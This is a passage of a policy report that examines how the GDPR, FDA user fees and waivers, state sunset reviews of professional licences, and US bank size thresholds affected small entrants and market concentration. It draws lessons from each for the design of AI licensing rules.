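The most dramatic estimates concern mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps that appeared in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. In their model of the app market, which compares long-run outcomes with and without the law, the GDPR reduces both app use and consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay, by about a third.

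The loss of many small apps matters even though most apps fail, because nobody can reliably predict which ones will succeed. If half as many developers try, some apps that would have become popular never appear.

Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns disputed the size of the effect in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022). They objected that the study had no control group of comparable apps that the GDPR did not affect, and that other changes in the Play Store might explain the exits better. For example, if Google removed low-quality apps in the same months, the exit figure would include those removals as effects of the law. This is a serious objection to the exit figure, and it also weakens the model's results, which depend on how much of the change in the market the GDPR caused.

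### Venture investment

Data on venture investment cover firms that had not yet launched a product. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, they estimated that the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones and the amount per deal by 39.6%. Among companies up to three years old, the number of deals fell by 19%.

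These percentages cannot simply be multiplied, because that would imply that total funding halved, while the paper's estimate was a fall of $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million, or about 15%. The result depends on the measure and on how each estimate treats large deals. The first version appeared only six months after the GDPR took effect. The published version used deals from 2014 to 2019, including about a year and a half under the law, as its authors explained in Competition Policy International. AdExchanger reported that version's finding as a relative fall of 36%.

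The comparison assumes that investment in Europe and America would have moved together without the GDPR. An American boom unrelated to the law would therefore look like a European decline. Still, two findings in the published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, suggest that the GDPR played a part. The effects were much weaker between the law's enactment in 2016 and its start in 2018, and they were largest among newer ventures, those that depend on data and those that sell to consumers. A general slump in European investment would not obviously have hit companies that use personal data harder than others. Wagman disclosed support from Data Catalyst, a technology policy organisation, which is a reason to want other researchers to replicate the results.

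A follow-up study suggests one way investment fell. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that established American investors were less often the lead or sole investor in EU deals. Lead investors judge a start-up's prospects and organise its financing, so an entrant that loses one may find it hard to replace with a more passive investor.

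### Which effects lasted

Two further papers examine website visits. The larger, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024), covers 6,387 websites in 24 industries. Average visits kept falling for 18 months, with the losses concentrated among the smallest websites and those visited for entertainment. Nearly a quarter of the websites, however, ended up with significant gains. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) compares popular and less popular websites.

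| Outcome | Early change | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Websites' use of vendors | Down 15% within a week | Recovered by the end of 2018 |
| Concentration among vendors | Up 17% | Faded overall by the end of 2018, but lasted in advertising |
| Weekly visits to websites | Down 4.9% after 3 months | Down 10% after 18 months |
| Concentration of visits on popular websites | Strongest after 3 to 9 months | Still present after 18 months |
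| New apps | Down by half | Unknown after 2019 |
| EU venture deals, compared with other regions | Fewer and smaller | Number and size unknown after 2019 |

The 17% rise in concentration, the best-known finding, was therefore mostly temporary. Whether Google's gain lasted is less certain than people often assume, because Peukert and colleagues' data end after six months. A later review of research on web tracking, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), says only that the GDPR "may have inadvertently" increased concentration in online advertising.

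### Why the largest firms lost least

Johnson and Shriver's *Data minimization & concentration* lists three ways the GDPR could favour large firms: compliance costs them less relative to their size, users more readily consent to a few names they recognise, and websites may prefer large vendors.

Fixed compliance costs fit the evidence on apps and new ventures best, since many app developers earn almost nothing and a small bill can make them quit. They explain the vendor data less well. A website can quickly drop a vendor by deleting a few lines of code, and vendor use fell suddenly because websites did this, which did not require any vendor to go out of business. A yearly compliance cost would also have kept burdening small vendors after 2018, by which time most of the rise in concentration had disappeared, but the effect of a one-off cost of preparing for the law could have faded.

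Websites' caution is the more convincing explanation. The GDPR makes a website answerable for its choice of vendors, and in 2018 nobody knew how strictly the authorities would apply it. An owner who could not check thirty vendors had good reason to keep the best known. When the feared fines did not come, many websites may have relaxed and added vendors again. But large vendors may also have had better products. A website that has to cut its list will keep the most useful services, in which case legal fear would explain little of the concentration. Consent has less support as a cause, because Johnson and colleagues did not find that websites' consent requests increased concentration.

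Enforcement also mattered. Concentration lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely, and the loss of website visits deepened with enforcement rather than at the compliance deadline. It is less clear whether uneven enforcement favoured large firms. Ireland's data protection authority leads most cases against Google and Meta, whose European headquarters are there, and critics have long accused it of being slow. Website owners might reasonably conclude that those companies were safe suppliers. Yet *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of tracking in British Android apps, points out that small tracking companies attract less scrutiny, which may let them compete with the leaders in ways that harm users' privacy. Lax enforcement can therefore also help entrants that are willing to break the rules.

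One market, for the software websites needed to ask visitors for consent, became less concentrated. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) reports that there were fewer than 20 suppliers before the GDPR, and that an Italian firm, Iubenda, served more than 40% of the websites that used one. Two competitors, Cookiebot and OneTrust, quickly eroded its lead, and Cookiebot's share in GDPR countries settled at about 25–28%. By 2021, however, few new suppliers were appearing, so most of the opportunity went to early entrants.

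### Gains that the studies do not count

The GDPR was meant to reduce data collection, so a 15% fall in vendor use is partly a success. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* also reports fewer trackers on websites and less matching of users' identities between tracking companies. Janßen and colleagues' estimate of lost consumer surplus does not include the value of privacy, as they acknowledge, so it cannot show whether the GDPR did more harm than good.

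Privacy can look like an economic loss in the data, because a visitor who refuses tracking may still read a page and buy the product without being counted. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver studied records from Adobe Analytics, a service that counts visits and sales for websites. Recorded page views and online revenue fell by about 12% after the GDPR took effect. They concluded that the fall combined lost records with a real loss of business.

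Researchers disagree about how much privacy improved in apps. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* describes European apps as less intrusive after the law, whereas *Before and after GDPR* finds no large effect on the distribution of third-party trackers. Both can be right if developers asked for fewer permissions but kept the same trackers.

Market measures don't capture some benefits of data protection law. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that Uber drivers have used their right to see the data the company holds on them to defend their rights as workers. Exempting small employers from the duty to provide this data would take the same tool away from their staff.

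### Widening the record-keeping exemption

The EU is close to replacing the 250-employee exemption. The Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees, and Parliament's committees asked for 1,000 in *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*. Negotiators settled on 1,000 in June 2026, and Parliament approved the law in November by 572 votes to 44, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*. In late November the Council of the EU still had to adopt it formally, according to the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The law will take effect 20 days after publication.

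The exceptions matter more than the new limit. Under the agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), an organisation below the limit must keep records only of processing that is likely to pose a *high* risk, or that forms part of a core business of monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Processing data regularly no longer removes the exemption by itself, so the ten-person company can stop documenting its payroll. Firms must still know their data well enough to judge which uses are risky, so the saving will be smaller than it sounds.

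The limit is based only on the number of employees, so an AI company with 900 staff and several billion euros in sales could qualify for any processing that was not high-risk or part of such a core business. The same law defines small mid-caps as firms with fewer than 1,000 staff and up to €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, while the AI Act sets the limit at 750 staff. A growing company could therefore be a small mid-cap under one law and a large company under the other. The Commission has five years to report on the definition and on whether to align it across EU laws.

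A separate and much broader reform of the GDPR is at an earlier stage. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), national governments agreed on their position in October and still have to negotiate with Parliament. They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and make AI training easier, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Easier training rules would help developers of every size, including the largest.

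### What carries over to AI developers

Of the GDPR's effects on competition, cautious customers' preference for well-known suppliers is probably the one that carries over best to AI licensing. A hospital or bank that must answer for a high-risk AI system has the same reason to choose a famous supplier as a website had when the GDPR took effect in 2018. Fee waivers and lighter duties would lower a new entrant's costs but would not reassure its customers. An exemption could even put customers off if they took it to mean that nobody had checked the product. A cheap certificate that customers trust, or early guidance on what they must check, would address their concerns more directly.

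The app figures are a poor guide to the effects of laws on frontier models. The GDPR applied to hobbyists who earned nothing from their apps, while the fuller duties in California, New York and Illinois begin at $500 million in revenue. The figures are more relevant to the EU's high-risk rules, which can apply to a company of ten people. The GDPR also provides no evidence of how much waiting for a licence would harm companies, because they could launch products without prior approval.

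The GDPR also directly affects competition in AI, because developers train models on personal data. A legal analysis, *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), explains that the law makes it harder to use data obtained through third parties but treats many uses by the company that controls the data as legitimate. A developer that already runs a search engine or social network has far more data of its own than a start-up, and keeping fewer records will not help the start-up close that gap.

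## Fee waivers and expiry dates in US drug approval and professional licensing

Unlike the GDPR, US drug law requires approval before a product goes on sale. A company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its drug is safe and effective, and it usually pays the agency to review the evidence. Congress began requiring proof of safety in 1938, after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people, and added proof of effectiveness in 1962.

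Supporters of AI licensing often propose the FDA as a model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for approving advanced AI models, cites the success of the FDA and the US aviation regulator. The FDA also has long experience with two of the protections for new entrants. It waives or reduces fees for small applicants, and its authority to collect those fees lapses every five years unless Congress renews it.

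### What applicants pay

A drug application that relies on clinical data costs $4,600,753 in the fiscal year to September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. After approval, the company pays $416,857 a year for each product, counting each strength of a drug separately, for up to five products per application. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee regardless of company size.

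A small company can have the application fee waived if it has fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates, has never filed an application and has no approved product. The waiver does not cover the yearly fee, as the FDA (2025) confirmed in talks with the industry. A company can also ask for relief from any of the fees by arguing that they would be a significant barrier to innovation.

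For medical devices, the FDA cuts most application fees by three quarters for companies with sales of $100 million or less. The law also waives the fee for a company's first high-risk device if its sales are $30 million or less. The device fees below come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

| Fee, fiscal year 2027 | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| New drug with clinical data | $4,600,753 | Nothing for the first application |
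| Approved drug, per product per year | $416,857 | $416,857 |
| High-risk device | $636,732 | $159,183, or nothing for some first applications |
| Device similar to one already on sale | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| Yearly registration of a device establishment | $13,785 | $13,785, with a possible hardship waiver after the first year |

Suppose a large company and a small one each win approval for one drug in a single strength and sell it for five years at these rates. The large company pays $6.7 million in total, while the small one pays $2.1 million because its application fee is waived. Without the waiver, that fee would equal 9% of the small company's yearly budget if the budget were $50 million, compared with 0.05% of a $10 billion budget for the large company.

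The drug waiver has a sharp cutoff at 500 employees. A company with 499 employees that hired one more before filing its first application would owe $4.6 million, so it would do better to delay the hire. The cutoff for the device discount has a smaller effect. A company whose sales pass $100 million pays $477,549 more for a high-risk device, which is less than 0.5% of its sales.

Other applicants pay for these waivers. The FDA sets its rates by comparing the resources it needs with the number of applications it expects, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. If it needed $320 million from 80 applications, each would cost $4 million. Waiving ten of those fees would raise the other 70 to about $4.6 million each. The FDA (2026) told industry negotiators that waivers help drive up the application fee. A small company pays a higher fee for its second drug application because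 other companies received waivers for their first.

### The larger costs of trials and delay

A fee waiver does not reduce an applicant's largest costs. In 2018, Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated the median cost of a pivotal trial, the kind that provides the main evidence for approval, at $19 million. The example below assumes that a company with one drug and a $50 million yearly budget runs two such trials and then waits a year for a decision.

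| Illustrative cost | Amount | Does the waiver help? |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $4.6 million | Yes |
| Two pivotal trials | $38 million | No |
| Twelve-month review, priced at monthly spending | $50 million | No |

The waiver removes about 5% of these costs. Counting the company's full monthly spending as the cost of waiting overstates the loss, because the company can use the time to prepare for manufacturing. Even so, a delay of about five weeks could cost it as much as the fee.

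Faster reviews may therefore help a small company more than free ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that reviews averaged more than 29 months in 1992, when Congress introduced the fees. The median is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. The Chamber, a business lobby, attributes the whole improvement to the fee programme, though other changes may have contributed. If the fees saved the company in the example even six months, that would be worth up to $25 million.

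The fees came with target dates for decisions, which have led approvals to bunch just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in that period have had noticeably different records once on the market. An AI authority that promised small developers quick decisions would need enough staff to make them without rushing.

Slow reviews may also discourage companies from starting projects. The Mercatus Center found that disease categories where past reviews had taken three months longer had, on average, one fewer drug in development. But some diseases may be harder to treat, which could explain both the longer reviews and the smaller number of drugs.

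### Why familiar companies wait less

Experienced companies have tended to get decisions sooner. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) studied 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months of review, the agency had approved more than 40% of applications from the largest companies and 15% of those from small ones. A company with 30 submissions could expect approval 15 to 18 months sooner than a company with one. For the small company in the example, 15 months of spending comes to more than $60 million, about 14 times the fee it saves.

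Carpenter and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to what the FDA has learned about each company. Approving a dangerous drug does lasting damage to the agency's reputation, so officials have reason to keep gathering information until they feel confident. Suppose they need 24 units of evidence and each month of review provides one. A newcomer with no record waits 24 months, while a company whose record already supplies ten units waits 14. Familiarity can help even a company with a slightly below-average safety record, because officials know what to expect from it.

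Familiarity alone accounted for 30–55% of the large companies' advantage. Together, familiarity and the favourable treatment of the first drugs for a disease explained up to 70%. Tests using companies' lobbying budgets, their age and whether they were American showed no consistent evidence of political influence. An honest agency can therefore favour incumbents without any pressure from them.

This evidence is limited because the lobbying figures came from 1997 and 1998 but were used for the whole period, and large companies may have filed better applications in ways the data do not capture. Mary Olson found that the advantage of size had disappeared by the late 1990s. However, Carpenter and colleagues estimated almost the same advantage before and after user fees arrived in 1992, so the fees do not seem to have removed it.

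They also found that leaving out unapproved drugs roughly halved the estimated effect of company size. China's published list of AI services also leaves out unapproved ones.

Small companies may also suffer more wrongful refusals. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, presents a theoretical model in which regulators are more likely to approve bad products from large companies and reject good ones from small companies when testing before submission is short. The pattern reverses when testing is long. Many AI evaluations take days or weeks, whereas drug trials take years, so an AI authority might be closer to the short-testing case. If so, a small developer would benefit from the right to submit more evidence after a refusal without starting again.

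### When being first is a disadvantage

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010) describes how regulators treat the first drugs for a disease more favourably than later ones. Its model predicts this even when the later drugs are better. Patients press hardest for approval when they have no treatment, and less once one is available.

Medical devices show the opposite pattern. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the companies that followed. She estimated that such a delay adds up to more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. At 7%, the delay would cost $3.5 million for a $50 million device, about seven times what the small-company discount saves. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be the first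 to seek approval for a new kind of device.

The difference depended more on whether the FDA had said what evidence it wanted than on technical novelty, which explained little of it. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports Stern's finding that, across nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, once the agency published formal guidance. Few measures to help entrants have such a large measured effect, and guidance costs applicants nothing.

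If the leading developers were the first to seek approval for models with new abilities, they would bear most of the uncertainty. Later developers would benefit if the authority then published its requirements, but if it settled them privately with each developer, every newcomer would face the same delay as the first.

Relaxing approval rules can also help small companies. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases in which the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device. Innovation increased most among smaller and less experienced firms, more firms entered, and the prices of procedures using those devices fell. Because the FDA already had years of experience with those devices, the result supports relaxing the rules for well-understood AI models more than for the most advanced ones.

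### Using fees to help AI entrants

*Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers to get authorisation before training a model above a high compute threshold. During training, the regulator and the developer would write a list of safety requirements and plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after the regulator had verified the results. The first developer would face the same uncertainty as the pioneer of a new medical device, but it would also help write requirements that might later apply to its competitors.

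*Certified Safe* also proposes using applicants' fees to fund help for entrants. This goes further than a waiver, because the fund could pay for tests and specialist advice that small developers would otherwise have to buy. If five large developers each paid $20 million a year and the authority set aside a tenth of the money, the fund would receive $10 million. That would cover the full compliance costs of two small developers, at the $5 million each used in the first section's example. Each large developer would contribute $2 million to the fund, or 0.02% of a $10 billion budget.

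Spending part of the fund on meetings before an application might help entrants more than grants would. Officials would get to know a new developer before its review began, which could reduce the familiarity gap that Carpenter and colleagues measured. But large developers would supply nearly all the money and might press for a smaller fund whenever the government renegotiated the fees.

### A fee law that expires every five years

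Congress has renewed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) six times since 1992, most recently on 30 September 2022, the last day of the previous term. The current term ends on 30 September 2027. If Congress let the fees expire, companies would still need the FDA's approval, because that requirement is permanent, but the agency would have less money to review their applications. Its base revenue from drug fees is about $1.5 billion this year.

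Companies and the FDA therefore both have a strong reason to want a renewal. Small companies with no other product have the most to lose from a lapse, because they would still be paying their staff while they waited. Anyone who can delay the renewal or decide its terms gains leverage.

The FDA negotiates those terms with the industry and must send them to Congress by 15 January 2027. In March, it met with two trade associations, BIO and PhRMA, whose delegations included staff from Pfizer, Eli Lilly, Amgen and Johnson & Johnson (FDA, 2026). BIO also represents many small biotechnology companies. The law requires separate monthly meetings with patient and consumer groups during the talks, and the FDA issued a notice inviting them to take part (FDA, 2025).

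When the negotiations began, FDA commissioner Marty Makary wanted lower fees, partly to reduce the barrier facing small companies (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*). The Trump administration later proposed using the fee system to move early drug trials to the United States, and restricting the small-business waiver to American companies.

The industry succeeded in changing the trial proposal. One version would have charged companies before they applied for approval, when many have no revenue. Industry negotiators told the FDA in January that fees might hit small companies disproportionately (FDA, 2026), and the two sides reached an impasse. By April, a discount of about $2 million for holding the first human trials in the United States had replaced a $10 million penalty for holding them abroad, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts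 FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). In this case, established companies' bargaining power also protected start-ups.

The agreed terms, summarised in Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), would end the small-business waiver for companies based outside the United States. They would also halve the application fee for any company whose application includes data from an early trial that began in the United States after 1 October 2027. The table shows the effect at this year's rates.

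| First application with clinical data | Fee now | Proposed, no new US trial | Proposed, with a new US trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $4.6 million | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Small American company | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Small foreign company | Nothing | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |

The discount could save a large company $2.3 million on every qualifying drug. It would not help a small American company filing its first application, because such a company already pays no fee. The restriction would affect foreign companies, which have received a quarter of the small-business waivers since 2022. Some of them might still qualify for relief on public-health or innovation grounds.

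The administration proposed the restriction, and industry negotiators accepted it after raising concerns about its effect on drugs for unmet medical needs. Large companies therefore do not appear to have devised it to hurt small foreign rivals. But the five-year deadline gave the administration an opportunity to reopen the waiver, and the companies that stood to lose it had little say.

Consumer groups had less influence than the industry. At an April meeting with the FDA (2026), some complained that the agreement included no measure of whether the fees were producing safer drugs. They also objected that independent researchers could not attend certain meetings between the agency and the industry.

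Congress also gains leverage, because a bill that nearly everyone wants to pass can carry measures that would fail by themselves. Holland & Knight (2026) expected members to try to add other health measures to the renewal, including changes to the Orphan Drug Act, which covers rare diseases. BioCentury, in *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025), found it hard to imagine either Congress or the White House resisting using the bill as a bargaining chip.

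The deadline can also weaken Congress. A 2018 Senate report, which industry negotiators quoted to the FDA (2026), raised the concern that the negotiated letters "presume that Congress will adopt suggested statutory changes". Legislators who receive a finished agreement months before the money runs out may find it risky to reopen one clause.

BIO (2026) and the Chamber of Commerce both support the new terms. A senior FDA official does not expect the November election results to prevent a renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. After six renewals, the expiry date mainly serves as a deadline for renegotiating the programme's terms. It has let Congress adjust fees and review targets regularly without putting the programme's survival in much doubt.

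### State reviews of professional licences

US states tried using expiry dates to end rules they no longer needed. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within five years. Many of these laws covered the boards that license occupations such as barbering. A board would close on a set date unless legislators voted to keep it.

In Colorado, a state department reviews each licensing requirement before it expires. The department collects evidence from licence holders and the public, then asks whether people would be at risk without the requirement and whether a lighter rule would protect them. It publishes a recommendation to keep, change or end the requirement. Legislators hold a hearing and must pass a bill to keep the requirement. Otherwise, the licensing board usually has a year to wind up its work.

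Sunset reviews ended few licensing requirements. In *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. At least two of these resulted from court rulings, not sunset reviews. Colorado's supreme court struck down the state's licensing law for private investigators in 1977, and Alabama's struck down one for interior designers in 2007. Meanwhile, licensing spread from about 5% of American workers in the early 1950s to roughly a quarter by 2008.

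The count excludes reviews that kept a licence but made it easier to obtain. It also cannot measure how many new licences legislators decided against because they would later have to defend them. Still, eight cases across 50 states are very few for a reform meant to make expiry the default.

Stigler's theory helps explain the result. Suppose a licence raises the income of 5,000 practitioners by $2,000 a year each, and 5 million residents bear the $10 million total, or $2 each. Practitioners will travel to a hearing to defend $2,000, but hardly any residents will do so to save $2. Workers kept out of the occupation lose more than residents do but, like companies not yet founded, have nobody to lobby for them.

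Reviewers also depend on the board for much of their information. A board can list the complaints it has handled, but nobody can easily count the people who went without a service because it cost too much. Ending a licensing requirement saves the state little money, since practitioners' fees often pay for the board. Practitioners who spent years qualifying can also reasonably say that suddenly letting in untrained competitors would be unfair to them.

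The exceptions had weaker defenders or an unusual opponent. Watchmakers, another of the eight cases, belonged to a shrinking trade. Courts could strike down a law without a majority of legislators. More recently, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed bills to renew licensing for homeowners' association managers in 2019 and private investigators in 2020. The state had brought back licensing for investigators after the 1977 ruling. Both licensing requirements expired even though the legislature had voted to keep them. Without expiry dates, the governor would have needed the legislature to repeal them.

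Some of the occupations later became licensed again. Alabama, for example, stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and resumed in 2013. A sunset clause can remove a licensing requirement, but an organised occupation can still ask for a new one.

### When a protective rule lapses

Colorado also stopped licensing funeral directors in 1983. Forty years later, investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in Penrose. The state passed a new licensing law in 2024, which takes effect in 2027. Licensing might not have prevented the abuse, since states that license funeral directors have had scandals too. But legislators restored it only after families had suffered great harm.

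A rule can also lapse despite broad support. Federal standards required security plans at chemical plants that terrorists might attack. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 in July 2023 to extend the standards, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate and they expired that month. Officials could no longer inspect the plants or enforce their security plans. New competitors could then avoid a security expense that existing plants had already paid and could not recover. The lapse may therefore have lowered a barrier to entry, but it did so by ending requirements meant to protect the plants from attack.

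A sunset clause is easiest to justify when legislators are unsure whether a rule will work and delay would do little harm. The clause gives them a deadline for collecting evidence, and it may persuade sceptics to accept a rule for a trial period. Legislators are unsure whether AI rules will work, but a lapse could leave the public exposed to a dangerous model, and repeated renewals favour the developers with the most lobbyists.

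The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. If a licensing duty lapses, developers can release models without permission. If only the authority's funding lapses, as it would at the FDA, they still need permission but wait longer for it. An end date on preemption, like the three-year limit in the June 2026 federal AI draft, could add state duties.

Legislators could make the incident-reporting and emergency powers in an AI law permanent, and put an expiry date on audit or licensing requirements whose value is less certain. If they had not decided by that date whether to renew a requirement, a single automatic one-year extension would prevent an accidental lapse while still forcing a decision. Relief for entrants should last at least as long as the duty it eases. Otherwise, a deadlocked legislature could leave small developers paying the full cost of a rule after their fee waiver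 had expired.

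## Bank size thresholds in the United States

An American bank needs a charter, a kind of licence, before it can take deposits. Many of its later duties depend on the size of its assets, mainly loans and securities. Economists have studied how banks behave near these thresholds, and in 2023 a bank in a middle tier with lighter rules collapsed.

### The thresholds of 2010 and 2018

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog, the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began to examine a bank once it reached $10 billion in assets, and the law capped the fees it earned on debit card payments. The bank also had to run a yearly stress test, which forecasts its losses and capital in a severe recession, and publish the results. Many more rules began at $50 billion, according to *US banks duck below asset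 thresholds to avoid rules*.

A 2018 law raised the upper threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion and stopped requiring stress tests at the $10 billion threshold. It left the Federal Reserve (the Fed) wide discretion over which stricter rules to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019, the Fed used that discretion to add requirements at $100 billion and create a further tier at $700 billion, according to a Reuters story carried by 凤凰网.

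| Assets | Main duties that began there under the 2010 law | Main duties that begin there now |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Consumer bureau examinations, cap on card fees, stress tests | Consumer bureau examinations, cap on card fees |
| $50 billion | Stricter rules for large banks | None of the 2010 rules for large banks |
| $100 billion | No further step | Stress tests by the Fed; rules on capital planning, liquidity and reporting |
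| $250 billion | No further step | Stricter standards that only Congress can remove |
| $700 billion | No further step | Some of the strictest rules, including daily reports |

### Staying below $10 billion or jumping past it

Liberty Street Economics found banks bunching just below the $10 billion threshold, as the theory of cliffs predicts. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the Dodd-Frank thresholds expanded their assets and loans more slowly. Share prices also implied that investors expected higher net regulatory costs for banks above the thresholds.

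The cap on card fees explains part of this. Banking Exchange's *10 bil threshold is a hurdle* reports that one bank expected to lose $2 million to $3 million a quarter, or $8 million to $12 million a year. A $10 billion bank that earns 1% a year on its assets makes $100 million. The cap alone would take about a tenth of that, and the bank would need roughly another $1 billion in assets to earn it back.

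A merger is the quickest way to add that much. Banks approaching $10 billion tended to slow their growth by taking in fewer new deposits, then to buy other banks to grow faster as they crossed the threshold. They also earned a lower return on assets while slowing their growth. Marsh and Jacobs of the Kansas City Fed likewise found that some banks near a key threshold grew more slowly while others grew faster, mostly through mergers. IntraFi's *Banks Manage the $10B Threshold as Loan Growth Strengthens* reports that banks still use both strategies in 2026.

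Under an AI law with a similar cliff, some entrants might likewise merge with each other or sell themselves to a larger company.

Economists can also use the amount of bunching to estimate what regulation costs, because a bank will hold back its growth only if doing so costs less than complying. For Dodd-Frank, these estimates are substantial but well below the costs that banks report. Legislators should probably be cautious about AI developers' estimates of their own compliance costs too.

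### French firms and the fiftieth employee

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these laws from data on the population of French firms between 1995 and 2007. It uses an economic model in which abler managers run larger firms. In the model, the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increases if the laws didn't exist, but the laws cause firms to cluster just below 50 employees and leave too few above. The paper then calculates what cost would produce the distortion in the data.

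Garicano and colleagues found that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, or €184,000 a year for a firm with 200 workers who cost €40,000 each. The total loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. They had reported a wider range in an earlier version, from below 1% to above 5%, so the total depends heavily on assumptions about wages. It also depends on the assumption that firm sizes would otherwise follow a smooth curve.

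Small firms gained the most and workers lost the most, probably because larger firms hire less, which leaves more workers available to small firms at lower wages. Protecting small firms can thus discourage them from growing large, which is a poor result if the aim is to produce challengers to the market leaders. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the French cost rises with every worker, whereas much of the cost of an AI audit is fixed.

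### The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had assets of about $210 billion, which put it between the $100 billion and $250 billion thresholds. Its customers were mostly technology companies backed by venture capital, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured. In March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on sales of securities. Customers withdrew $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed it, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

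The Fed's own review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, put SVB's directors and managers first among the causes of the failure. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and done too little about those they identified (Federal Reserve, 2023). The review cited lighter rules as well, finding that SVB had faced lower capital and liquidity requirements (quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). It concluded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

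SVB also grew too fast for the Fed's stress-test schedule. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, according to Shearman's *The regulatory post mortem reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*. The Fed gives banks time to adjust after they pass $100 billion in assets and then tests those in the lowest large-bank tier only every other year, so SVB would not have faced its first Fed stress test until 2024, a year after it failed.

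Others blame SVB's failure almost entirely on its managers and supervisors. The Fed's inspector general did not blame the lighter rules for weak supervision, except during the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, according to *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) by Davis Polk, a law firm that advises large banks.

A newer review by the consulting firm Starling goes further. Michelle Bowman, who now has Barr's former job, announced its first findings in September 2026. She said that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but that examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake, and that the 2018 law had not caused their delays (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). According to a second set of findings, described in EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul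 after SVB failure* (2026), supervisors took substantial action, but it did not fix the bank's problems.

Both reviews came from parties with a stake in the outcome. Fed staff carried out Barr's review quickly and with a limited scope, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. Bowman's Fed commissioned Starling's review while she was preparing to raise the thresholds, and had not released the full report when she announced the first findings. Those findings mainly assessed three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026) in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report an attempt to rewrite history. In October, *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) still blamed the Fed board's decisions for the conditions that led to the collapse.

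Starling's conclusion about the 2018 law is also narrow. Even if the law did not slow supervisors down, it could have left SVB with too little capital and too few assets it could sell quickly. Supervisors' hesitancy is a reason to have automatic requirements, since a bank has to meet those whether or not an examiner is willing to act. Stricter requirements could hardly have covered $140 billion in withdrawals over two days, but they might have forced SVB to deal with its losses before customers panicked.

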